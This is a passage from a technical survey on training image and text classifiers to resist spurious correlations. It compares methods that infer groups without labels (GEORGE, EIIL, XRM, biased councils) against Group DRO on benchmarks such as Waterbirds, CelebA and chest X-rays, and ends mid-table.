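An ensemble is well suited to data with several spurious attributes because its members can specialize. In *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) trained a network on digit images in which up to seven other properties correlated with the digit, and tested how well they could read each property from different depths of the network. Texture was easiest to read in the first of four blocks, while position and scale were easiest in the last. Their method therefore attaches an auxiliary classifier to each block and penalizes neighbouring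 classifiers for giving similar outputs. Each block also has its own debiased classifier. The method combines the outputs of all four to make predictions, whereas LWBC discards its committee after training.

### A biased council for medical images

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, combine a committee with a different training loss. Their council is one network with several output heads. Each head starts from its own random weights and trains with the GCE loss on its own random subset. Let $p$ be the average probability that the heads give to the correct label, and $\tilde p$ the probability that the final classifier gives to it. For tasks with two classes, the final classifier minimizes

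$$p\,(-\log \tilde p) + \lambda (1-p)\Big(-\log\big[\tilde p(1-p) + p(1-\tilde p)\big]\Big).$$

The first term favours agreement with the council and counts most when the council is right, while the second favours disagreement and counts most when the council is wrong. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the loss is cross-entropy at $p = 1$ and $\lambda$ times cross-entropy at $p = 0$. This makes $\lambda$ similar to JTT's upweighting factor.

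In between, the loss behaves differently from a simple weight. With $\lambda = 100$ and $p = 0.9$, the second term is much stronger than the first and pushes the final classifier towards the wrong label. The council therefore has to be almost certain about bias-aligned examples, which is a good reason to train it with GCE.

Luo and colleagues prove that if the council relies only on the spurious attribute, the classifier that minimizes this loss relies only on the real feature. In their setting the real feature always equals the label, so the same classifier would also minimize ordinary cross-entropy. The proof therefore does not show why training with the new loss should be better at finding this classifier.

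Their hardest test is recognizing pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. The training set contains 5,000 pneumonia cases from one source and 5,000 healthy cases from the other, plus 50 healthy cases from the first and 50 pneumonia cases from the second, so 99% of the images are bias-aligned. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a random pneumonia case gets a higher score than a random healthy case, which is 50% for guessing. The balanced AUC is the mean of the AUCs on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images.

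| Method | Bias-aligned AUC | Bias-conflicting AUC | Balanced AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.0% | 4.9% | 52.0% |
| JTT | 97.0% | 19.5% | 58.3% |
| LfF | 77.5% | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biased council | 75.1% | 81.2% | 78.2% |
| Group DRO | 74.3% | 85.2% | 79.7% |

ERM learned the source almost perfectly and ranked nearly every bias-conflicting pair in the wrong order. JTT corrected little of this. The council did much better than LfF on bias-conflicting images and came within two points of Group DRO's balanced AUC without using group labels in training.

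The advantage was smaller in the other tests. On all test images together, the council's AUC was 19 points above ERM's in the 99% bias-aligned scenario and 10 points above in the 90% scenario. Luo and colleagues also tested four scenarios with other spurious attributes: gender (two scenarios) and chest drains (one) in diagnosing a collapsed lung, and age in predicting heart disease. In these, the council scored between 0.2 points below ERM and 2.5 points above it. Its average over all seven scenarios was 80.4%, compared with 76.7% for LfF, 76.1% for JTT and 73.8% for ERM.

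It is hard to tell how much of this comes from having several heads. Luo and colleagues report that using more than one generally helps, but they chose between 2 and 128 with no obvious pattern. For the pneumonia task, they used 16 heads when 99% of examples were bias-aligned, 64 at 95% and 2 at 90%. The council also differs from LfF in the final classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 300 across the scenarios. Luo and colleagues argue that LWBC's weights may overemphasize bias-conflicting examples, but they did not test LWBC on their data.

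## Can the groups be inferred and then treated as labels?

JTT, LfF and LWBC all give weights to individual examples. Another approach assigns every training example to a pseudo-group and then applies Group DRO, or another method made for group labels, as if these assignments were true group labels. This allows each pseudo-group to have its own weight. JTT multiplies its whole error set by a single factor, although waterbirds on land need a much larger factor than landbirds on water. If the selected images of each class form their own pseudo-group, Group DRO can adjust the two weights separately. However, the second stage cannot correct a wrong assignment.

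### Clustering features within each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, proposed a method called GEORGE, which looks for groups as clusters in a network's features:

1. Train a network by ERM on the class labels.
2. Take each example's features from just before the last layer and compress them to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately.
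4. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare groups that matter most. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters by scoring how well separated they are, splits these clusters further to find small ones it missed, and filters out splits that look spurious.

The method assumes that each group forms its own cloud of points in feature space. Sohoni and colleagues give a good argument that the groups should at least differ there. The last layer receives only the features, so a large gap in accuracy between blond men and blond women means that their features are distributed differently. They also prove that if every group is Gaussian and the right feature space is known, the excess worst-group loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it would with true labels. But two groups can differ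 along one direction while varying much more along others, and a clustering algorithm may then divide the class in some other way.

Clustering can also find groups that nobody thought to label. On a set of skin-lesion photographs, 70% of GEORGE's runs produced a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% of the images had required a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other benign cluster. The ERM classifier did worse on these lesions than on the rest.

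### A contaminated pseudo-group

GEORGE's clusters often included many examples from outside the intended group. Sohoni and colleagues measured precision, the share of a cluster that belongs to the intended group, and recall, the share of the group that ends up in the cluster. For blond men in CelebA, precision was 14% and recall was 88%. When they clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, precision rose to 93% and recall fell to 68%.

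The next table applies these figures to the 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women in the training set. It uses invented losses of 2.0 for each man and 0.1 for each woman.

| Pseudo-group | Blond men | Blond women | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of ERM features | 1,220 | 7,500 | 0.37 |
| Cluster of pretrained features | 940 | 70 | 1.87 |
| True group | 1,387 | 0 | 2.00 |

The women's lower losses pull down the first cluster's average, which hides most of the men's loss. If a cluster of non-blond people has an average loss of 0.5, Group DRO will shift weight to that cluster instead. Even if the contaminated first cluster gets half of the total weight, the men get only 7% of the total. That is still about eight times their weight under ERM, so a contaminated pseudo-group can help, but much less than a clean one.

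More generally, suppose bias-conflicting examples make up a share $p_1$ of one pseudo-group and $p_2$ of another in the same class. If their average loss is $L_c$ and that of bias-aligned examples is $L_a$ in both, the two pseudo-groups' losses differ by

$$(p_1 - p_2)(L_c - L_a).$$

The first factor is 1 with true labels, about 0.91 with the pretrained clusters, about 0.13 with the ERM clusters, and zero with a random split. A random split therefore gives Group DRO no useful information about the groups.

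This matches the CelebA results, where GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3% with the pretrained features, close to the 89.3% that Group DRO reached with true labels. The better clusters had lower recall, so contamination apparently hurt accuracy more than missing members did. A classifier that learns to recognize 940 blond men will probably also recognize many of the other 450.

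A cluster's size can also provide information that its average loss hides. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, train a base network for 100 epochs, cluster the features of each class with the k-means algorithm (set to eight clusters), and then train a second network with a weight for each cluster. If cluster $k$ has $N_k$ examples and an average loss of $\bar\ell_k$ under the second network, each of its examples gets the weight

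$$\omega_k = \frac{\bar\ell_k}{N_k}.$$

An example in a cluster of 1,000 with an average loss of 0.5 counts 20 times as much as one in a cluster of 10,000 with an average loss of 0.25. The method smooths the weights over time and, unlike Group DRO, never concentrates on a single worst cluster.

On CelebA hair colour, weighting by loss alone raised worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 57.4%. Weighting by size alone gave 76.6%, and using both gave 82.5%. Seo and colleagues note that loss-only weighting is close to GEORGE. Part of the gain from size weighting probably comes from rebalancing the classes, because size weights give every class the same total weight when each has the same number of clusters. But class weighting alone reached only 53.6%, so the clusters must have contributed a good deal.

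### Why clusters that separate digits can fail on faces

Seo and colleagues observe that GEORGE and LfF work well on small artificial datasets such as MNIST but improve little on CelebA. Clustering probably helps less on CelebA because images within a class vary in more ways. Coloured images of the same digit differ mainly in colour and handwriting, and colour is the more obvious difference. Blond people differ in age, pose, make-up, lighting and other things, and nothing makes a clustering algorithm group them by gender rather than by one of these. Even on plain digits, GEORGE split the sevens into two handwriting styles in 60% of runs.

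The network's training may add to the problem, because training a network to recognize blond hair does little to preserve differences among blond people that don't help with that task. Pretrained features avoid this, but on the other datasets that Sohoni and colleagues tested, clustering them gave worse results than clustering ERM features. They leave open how to choose between the two kinds of features automatically.

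### Looking for a split that violates an invariance condition

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, do not need the groups to form clusters. Their method, EIIL, divides the training data into two "environments" between which the relation between label and spurious attribute differs as much as possible. It starts from a condition that a model free of the spurious attribute should satisfy. If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's output for an input, then for every value $h$

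$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_2].$$

Among images to which the model gives the same output, the share of waterbirds should be the same in both environments. A model that relies only on whether the background is water or land gives all water images the same output. If one environment contains the waterbirds on water and the other contains the landbirds on water, the shares for that output are 100% and 0%, the largest possible violation.

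EIIL works as follows:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each environment, and adjust these probabilities to make the violation as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the resulting environments, either with Group DRO or with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which seeks features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

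Step 2 measures the violation by the size of a gradient,

$$\left\lVert \nabla_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i), y_i\big) \right\rVert \quad \text{at } w = 1,$$

where $q_i(e)$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$, and $w$ is a number that scales the model's outputs up or down. Scaling up lowers the loss on examples that the model gets right, and scaling down lowers it on those it gets wrong. The two effects cancel in a mixed environment. With two classes and the usual logistic loss, the gradient is therefore largest when one environment contains all the correct predictions and the other all the mistakes. In that case, EIIL's ideal split is the same as JTT's division into the error set and the rest, although the method reaches it by a different argument.

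EIIL also depends on a model whose mistakes come from the spurious attribute. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only that attribute, the split that most violates the condition separates bias-aligned from bias-conflicting examples. ERM produces nearly such a model on coloured digits. On Waterbirds, the ERM model uses both bird and background, so the guarantee does not apply, but the inferred split was still useful.

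### Using mistakes on held-out examples

A network can memorize a waterbird on land and then classify it correctly, which hides the example from any method that looks for mistakes. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by judging each training example with a network that has not trained on it. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), uses two networks:

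1. Divide the training set randomly into halves and assign one half to each network.
2. At every training step, update each network on its own half and let it predict the labels of the other half.
3. Where a network confidently predicts a different label for a held-out example, replace that example's label with the prediction, with a probability that depends on the confidence.
4. After training, put an example in the "mistake" environment if either network gets its original label wrong.
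5. Combine the class and the environment into pseudo-groups, and train a new model on them with Group DRO.

With $n$ classes and a probability $p$ for the predicted class, the chance of replacing the label in step 3 is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

For two classes this is $2p - 1$, which is 0 for a guess ($p = 0.5$) and 0.8 when $p = 0.9$. Suppose an image shows a waterbird on land, and the first network, which has not trained on it, gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9. The image then has an 80% chance of being labeled a landbird in the second network's training data, which strengthens that network's association between land and landbirds. The second network's predictions for the first network's half become more biased in turn, and the labels gradually come to describe the background.

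Pezeshki and colleagues added this feedback because ordinary networks are not biased enough. Their ERM baseline on Waterbirds classified about 62% of the worst group correctly, so inferring groups from its mistakes would leave many bias-conflicting images among the bias-aligned ones and make $p_1 - p_2$ smaller. In their ablations, both the held-out halves and the label changes were essential. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels belonged to the two smallest groups, and the number of changed labels levelled off during training, so XRM does not need early stopping.

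XRM assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the real features, though it assumes nothing about clusters. When Pezeshki and colleagues reversed the order of difficulty on coloured digits, so that colour defined the label and shape was spurious, XRM did worse than ERM.

Inferred groups can also be better than the ones supplied with a dataset. In one two-class version of coloured digits, the two supplied environments differ only in how often colour agrees with the label, 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Creager and colleagues point out that splitting the examples by whether colour agrees with the label gives a much stronger contrast. On the ColorMNIST benchmark of Pezeshki and colleagues, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 10.1% with the supplied environments and 69.7% with the ones XRM inferred.

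### Distance from the class average

Two recent methods infer groups from how far an example lies from the average of its class. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) treats an example as part of the minority if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. For instance, a waterbird on land counts as a minority example if its features are closer to the landbird average than to the waterbird average.

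This requires a strong spurious feature. In their theoretical model, the real feature is $+1$ or $-1$, the spurious feature is $+B$ or $-B$, and the two agree in a share $\rho$ of the examples. The rule then separates the groups on average if

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1.$$

At $\rho = 0.95$, $B$ only has to exceed 1.05, but at $\rho = 0.6$ it has to exceed 2.24. The memorization-guided debiasing study found that a network learns the spurious feature first under a condition with the same form as this inequality. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit their method.

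Their second stage, which does not use Group DRO, averages the minority and majority of each class with equal weight, so that the spurious feature cancels out in the resulting class centre. It then learns to rescale and shift each feature so that examples move towards this centre, and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of minority and majority examples. When they learned the rescaling from random groups instead of the inferred ones, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.1% to 74.0%, hardly above ERM's 72.6%.

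Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, published in August 2026, use a related measure. They first train a network briefly by ERM and compute a prototype $\mu_c$ for each class, which is the average direction of its features. An example with features $\phi(x)$ and label $y$ then has the margin

$$s = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{\text{other}}).$$

A low margin means the example looks almost as much like the other class as its own, or more like the other class. ProME puts the half of the training set with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other. It then continues training with penalties that discourage the network from behaving differently in the two. Finally, it fits a new last layer to several saved versions of the network, using validation data with group labels, and keeps the best.

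Splitting at the median avoids guessing how rare the bias-conflicting examples are, but it guarantees that some examples are put in the wrong group. On Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images are bias-conflicting. Even if all of them had the lowest margins, they would make up only 10% of the low-margin half. Wang and colleagues report a share of 68%. This is impossible for the training set and appears to refer to a sample of test images, where bias-conflicting examples are much more common.

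The split seems to help the network before the last layer is refitted. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 78.9% with the penalties and 73.0% without them. After refitting, it was 90.3% with them and 90.7% without, so the pseudo-groups made no visible difference to the final classifier in this test. The group-labelled validation data probably account for most of the final classifier's accuracy.

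### Removing the class from the features

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, get their biased classifier from CLIP, the pretrained model that matches images with text. CLIP represents both as vectors in the same space, so the text "a photo of a waterbird" gives a direction associated with waterbirds. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the vectors for the class names, then

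$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

removes those directions from an image's features. A linear classifier trained on what remains has lost much of the direct information about the class and has to rely more on whatever else predicts the label, such as the background. Zhu and colleagues prove for linear regression that the weight on the spurious feature rises if that feature is positively correlated with the part that was removed, after allowing for the features that remain.

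The method therefore assumes that the text vectors capture the class and leave the spurious attribute mostly intact. This assumption may not always hold, since CLIP's vector for "waterbird" could easily encode some information about water.

The pseudo-groups divide each class by whether the biased classifier was right. On Waterbirds, it misclassified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and these made up 44% of the images it got wrong. JTT's approach found 44 of the 56, but they made up only 24% of the images it selected. The improvement over JTT was therefore almost entirely in selecting fewer other images.

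The second stage trains another linear classifier to predict the pseudo-group instead of the class. During training, the method adds the logarithm of each pseudo-group's share of the data to that group's score. For groups with shares of 73% and 1.2%, this puts the rarer one at a disadvantage of about 4.1, so the classifier has to compensate by giving it higher scores. At test time the method drops the adjustment, and the rare group keeps its higher scores. The method also sums the weights of all pseudo-groups in the same class, which turns the group predictor into a class predictor.

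Zhu and colleagues also ran this second stage with true group labels, which shows directly how much the assignment errors reduce performance. Their third dataset, MetaShift, contains photos of cats and dogs taken indoors or outdoors.

| Worst-group accuracy by source of groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier on full features | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Biased classifier without class directions | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
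| True group labels | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Removing the class directions helps most on CelebA, where it adds 21 points and almost closes the gap to true labels. The remaining errors in the pseudo-groups lower the score by 2.5 points on Waterbirds and by half a point or less on the other two datasets. Pseudo-groups evidently do not have to be exact, at least for a linear classifier on CLIP features.

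### Learning the attribute from a few labels

All these methods infer the groups without being told what the spurious attribute is. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a network to predict the attribute from a small set of examples with group labels. This method assumes only that the attribute is visible in the input and that a network can learn it from a few examples, so it needs neither separate clusters nor a biased classifier.

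The attribute predictor learns from the true attributes of labelled examples and from its own sufficiently confident predictions on unlabelled ones. Training on its own predictions can reinforce an imbalance between groups, because the predictor becomes confident about common groups first and then trains on even more examples from them.

Nam, Kim and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each pseudo-group so that no group contributes more training examples than the group with the fewest labels. If that group has 20 labelled examples and 30 confident predictions, it contributes 50 examples, so a group with 40 labelled examples may add only its 10 most confident predictions.

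The predictor also never labels examples it trained on. The method divides the unlabelled data into parts, trains the predictor on some, predicts the attribute for the rest, and repeats until every example has a pseudo-group. Group DRO then trains the final classifier on all of these examples, including those with uncertain predictions, and uses the labelled examples for validation. On CelebA, 993 labelled faces were enough to reach about the same worst-group accuracy as labels on the whole training set, though someone still had to know that gender was the attribute to label.

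## How close do label-free methods come to Group DRO?

A worst-group accuracy of 81% is a large improvement if ERM scores 47%, but hardly any if ERM scores 80%. One way to allow for this is to compute the share of the gap between ERM and Group DRO that a method closes. With worst-group accuracy throughout,

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{method}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ERM}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{Group DRO}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ERM}}}.$$

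A method that matches ERM closes 0% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, and one that matches Group DRO closes 100%. The share is negative for a method that does worse than ERM and above 100% for one that beats Group DRO. JTT closes 75% of the gap in the original evaluation but under 10% in a later one, mainly because the later ERM baseline is much stronger.

### JTT in its original evaluation

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, LfF, CVaR DRO and Group DRO on four datasets. They tuned every method for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The last two columns follow from their results.

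| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Share closed by LfF | Share closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 29% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 72% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 23% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 11% | 95% |
| Mean share | | | | | 34% | 75% |

CVaR DRO closes an average of 21% of the gap to Group DRO. These averages weight each dataset equally, so a point gained on MultiNLI, where the gap is 9.8 points, counts more than four times as much as a point gained on CelebA, where the gap is 41.7 points. Averaging the accuracies before computing the share gives 78% for JTT.

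The 95% on CivilComments is the least informative of the four shares. Group DRO was trained on the four coarse groups there, which probably lowered its score. Liu and colleagues also note that balancing the labels does about as well as Group DRO on this dataset, and JTT's error set has much the same effect as balancing.

The share also depends heavily on which scores are used for ERM and Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues measured 87.1% for Group DRO on Waterbirds. Using that score instead of 91.4% would raise JTT's share from 75% to 97%. Keeping 91.4% but using their ERM score of 85.5% would lower the share to 20%. JTT's accuracy is 86.7% in all three calculations.

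### LWBC on CelebA

LWBC, the committee method of Kim and colleagues, reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on CelebA hair colour. They list ERM at 47.2% and Group DRO at 88.5%, so LWBC closes

$$\frac{85.5 - 47.2}{88.5 - 47.2} = \frac{38.3}{41.3} \approx 93\%$$

of the gap. On the same list, JTT closes 82% and EIIL, which infers groups from a reference model's mistakes, closes 87%.

However, these scores come from different networks as well as different methods. ERM, JTT, EIIL and Group DRO used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. LWBC used the smaller ResNet-18, which Kim and colleagues trained from scratch on CelebA by self-supervision, meaning without class labels. This training helped LWBC, but the smaller network probably hurt its scores.

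Using the ERM score on LWBC's own backbone, 38.5%, partly corrects for this and gives a share of 94%, almost the same as before. With an ImageNet backbone, where ERM scored 28.0% and LWBC 76.6%, the share is 80%. With a backbone trained on CelebA's class labels, where ERM scored 45.2% and LWBC 61.1%, it is only 37%. All three calculations still use the 88.5% that Group DRO reached with ResNet-50. A clean comparison would also need Group DRO's score on each of the three backbones, which could be higher or lower.

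Another comparison in the same paper uses a different Group DRO result and reverses the order. There, Group DRO has an unbiased accuracy of 85.4% on CelebA hair colour, below LWBC's 88.9%. The table with the worst-group scores lists 93.1% for Group DRO, but this may be an average accuracy, since the ERM figure in the same column is an average.

Luo and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, since they tested ERM, JTT, LfF, Group DRO and their own biased council on the same chest X-rays. In their hardest scenario, the council closed 95% of the gap in balanced AUC between ERM and Group DRO, compared with 68% for LfF and 23% for JTT. This is good evidence that a committee can come close to Group DRO when the correlation is very strong, although it comes from only one task.

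### What happens when ERM is tuned as carefully

Idrissi and colleagues reran JTT and Group DRO alongside ERM and four simple ways of balancing the data. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings per dataset and ran each combination five times. All methods used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for text. They chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

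| Method | Group labels in training | Mean worst-group accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | −56% |
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 0% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 9% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 39% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 70% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 76% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 100% |

JTT's lead over ERM almost disappeared. Comparing the means over the same four datasets shows where it went.

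| Mean worst-group accuracy | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.3% | 73.5% | +12.2 |
| JTT | 77.4% | 74.1% | −3.3 |
| Group DRO | 82.0% | 80.5% | −1.5 |

JTT's lead over ERM shrank from 16.2 points to 0.6, and the better ERM baseline accounts for about four fifths of the drop. Even with all of its original scores, JTT would have led this baseline by only 3.9 points. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 85.6%, close to its original result, but ERM rose from 72.6% to 85.5%. On CelebA, ERM rose from 47.2% to 79.7%, which left little room for any method to improve on it.

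The strong CelebA baseline does not seem to be due to chance. ERM's five best hyperparameter combinations scored between 75.4% and 80.8%, and all five used a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.1. Strong weight decay alone cannot explain these scores, since ERM scored only 37.8% on CelebA when Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty of the same nominal size. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best epoch of each run, and some of these choices probably made the difference.

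The equal budget may have been somewhat unfair to JTT, which has two extra settings, the length of the first stage and the upweighting factor. On CelebA, the search space contained 105 combinations for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, not counting the stopping epoch. Fifty random draws cover up to 48% of ERM's combinations but less than 3% of JTT's. JTT scored 75.6% on CelebA, below its original 81.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. A longer search might have recovered some of the loss. It would not help on Waterbirds, where JTT did about as well as before.

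Differences of a point or two in this comparison are hard to distinguish from noise. MultiNLI's classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling discards only 309 of its 206,175 sentence pairs and is practically the same as ERM. Yet class subsampling scored 64.9% on MultiNLI, and ERM scored 67.6%. The only statistically significant difference among the methods without group labels was class subsampling's low score on CivilComments.

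Class reweighting closed 72% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on CivilComments and 44% on CelebA, but only 4% on MultiNLI, where the classes were already almost balanced. MultiNLI is therefore the clearest case in which neither JTT nor class balancing could replace group labels.

### A comparison over twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best and reran it with three random seeds. In total, they trained over 10,000 models.

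They repeated the comparison with different access to group labels. When labels were available throughout, they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set to find the best each algorithm could do. When no labels were available, algorithms that need groups used classes as the groups. The table gives mean scores for some of the algorithms. "Classifier retraining" means freezing the backbone and retraining the last layer on balanced training data, while "last-layer retraining" does this on validation data, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

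| Method | 12 datasets, with group labels | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, with group labels | 12 datasets, without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 55.0% | 60.7% | 52.9% |
| ERM | 62.0% | 65.6% | 59.9% |
| CVaR DRO | 63.3% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| JTT | 64.2% | 68.9% | 60.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 67.8% | 79.9% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 78.6% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining | 70.4% | 77.2% | 66.1% |
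| Reweighting | 70.8% | 79.5% | 63.6% |

With group labels, JTT ranks 11th of the 19 algorithms in the overall results and LfF ranks last. Without group labels, JTT ranks 10th of 17 and LfF is last again. In that setting, Group DRO uses classes as its groups, so it needs no group labels either. It beat JTT by 4.4 points on average and by 20 on CelebA (68.3% against 48.3%), so the class labels that every method already has were more useful there than JTT's mistakes.

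The 12-dataset means are less reliable than they look because they include some figures that are not worst-group accuracies. For the image dataset Living17, the overall table lists ERM at 28.2%, but the detailed results give that figure as the average accuracy and 8.7% as the worst-group accuracy. The overall table and the detailed results also disagree for a chest X-ray dataset and a collection of clinical notes. They agree on the four familiar datasets, so the middle column of the table is safer to use.

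The range of settings searched may also have lowered some methods' scores. For image networks, Yang and colleagues list the learning rate and batch size as the general settings they varied, but not weight decay, which Group DRO often needs. That could be one reason Group DRO scored only 78.6% on Waterbirds. JTT's first stage always took between 20% and 80% of the training steps, which is at least 2.4 epochs on CelebA, although Liu and colleagues had found one epoch best. JTT scored 70.0% on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points.

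The next table shows the share of the gap that JTT closed in each of the three evaluations. For SubpopBench, it uses the results with group labels.

| Share of gap closed by JTT | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75% | 6% | 31% |
| CelebA | 81% | −57% | 28% |
| MultiNLI | 48% | −1% | 25% |
| CivilComments | 95% | 76% | 9% |
| From the mean accuracies | 78% | 9% | 25% |

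JTT did not come close to Group DRO in either of the independent evaluations. Its share on CivilComments ranges from 9% to 95%, so a single figure can't summarize its performance even on one dataset. LfF's worst-group accuracy on CelebA also varies, from 77.2% in the first evaluation to 53.0% in the third, and Kim and colleagues list it at 70.6%.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the datasets by their main problem. Without group labels, existing algorithms consistently improved on ERM when the problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class. They improved little when one attribute value was rare, which is how the benchmark classifies MultiNLI. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' finding that no label-free method came within ten points of Group DRO on MultiNLI.

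### Cases where a label-free method scores higher

On Colored MNIST, LfF beat Group DRO at every strength of correlation that Nam and colleagues tested.

| Unbiased accuracy by bias-aligned share | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
| 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |

In the last row, LfF closes 115% of the gap in unbiased accuracy, beating Group DRO by 3.7 points. That lead would not be convincing by itself, because the standard deviations over three runs are 2.0 points for LfF and 2.7 for Group DRO. But LfF also beat Group DRO in seven of eight comparisons on two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, by up to 9.3 points, and lost the eighth by 0.1.

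One likely reason is that the bias-conflicting groups are small. At a bias-aligned share of 99.5%, each has only about three images, which a network can easily memorize. If Group DRO starts with equal weights for all 100 groups, each of these images gets about 1,800 times the weight of a bias-aligned one. LfF does not divide the bias-conflicting images into groups, so each image's weight depends only on its own losses.

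The choice of measure also favours LfF, because Group DRO targets the worst group rather than the mean over all groups. Nam and colleagues give this as the reason LfF beat Group DRO on another task, recognizing heavy make-up in CelebA. LWBC also beat Group DRO on that task.

| CelebA heavy make-up | Bias-aligned accuracy | Bias-conflicting accuracy | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.3% | 33.8% | 62.0% |
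| LfF | 86.9% | 45.5% | 66.2% |
| LWBC | 86.4% | 51.3% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 79.5% | 50.2% | 64.9% |

LfF leads in unbiased accuracy only because of the bias-aligned images, since it is almost five points behind Group DRO on the bias-conflicting ones. LWBC leads on both, but by only one point on the bias-conflicting images, where its standard deviation is 5.7. LWBC's unbiased accuracy is printed as 70.3% but should be 68.9%, the mean of the other two figures, which is still four points above Group DRO. Neither comparison includes worst-group accuracy, which Group DRO is designed to improve, so these results do not show that LfF or LWBC beats Group DRO on that measure.

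A weak Group DRO baseline may also be part of the explanation. On CelebA hair colour, Nam and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 84.2% for LfF and 85.4% for Group DRO. Yang and colleagues report 78.3% for LfF and 92.6% for Group DRO, a gap of more than 14 points instead of about one. The networks and tuning differ, so it is hard to say which gap is more typical. Still, Group DRO can do considerably better on this task than it did in Nam and colleagues' comparison.

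### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer label-free methods report worst-group accuracies around 90% on Waterbirds or CelebA, about the same as Group DRO's best scores. The comparison depends on which Group DRO score one uses. One 2025 paper reports 90.6% for Group DRO on Waterbirds and another reports 78.6%, so Zhu and colleagues' 84.3% is about six points below the first and six above the second.

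Results within a single study are more informative, especially when only the source of the groups changes. Zhu and colleagues did nearly as well with inferred groups as with true ones, and in Kumar's experiment the fragility test gave 82% of the improvement over ERM that true group labels did. Neither study used Group DRO for its second stage, so these results measure the quality of the inferred groups rather than how the methods compare with Group DRO.

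The Waterbirds scores above 90% are also less impressive next to a simple baseline. Yang and colleagues got 89.0% by retraining the last layer on class-balanced validation data, without an auxiliary model or group labels. The validation set's even split of backgrounds probably explains much of this score, as it does for Ye and colleagues. The same baseline reached only 73.7% on CelebA, so Ye and colleagues' 84.4% there is stronger evidence of progress.

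In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 20% over ERM across four image and text benchmarks and a medical dataset. Their method keeps the backbone frozen and adds only a few minutes of training. They report a gain of 18.5 points on Waterbirds, but it would be 5.6 points if measured against the ERM baseline from Idrissi and colleagues.

The last column of the table covers labels used to fit the classifier. Group labels on validation data can also affect the choice of settings.

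| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Backbone | Group labels used to fit the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
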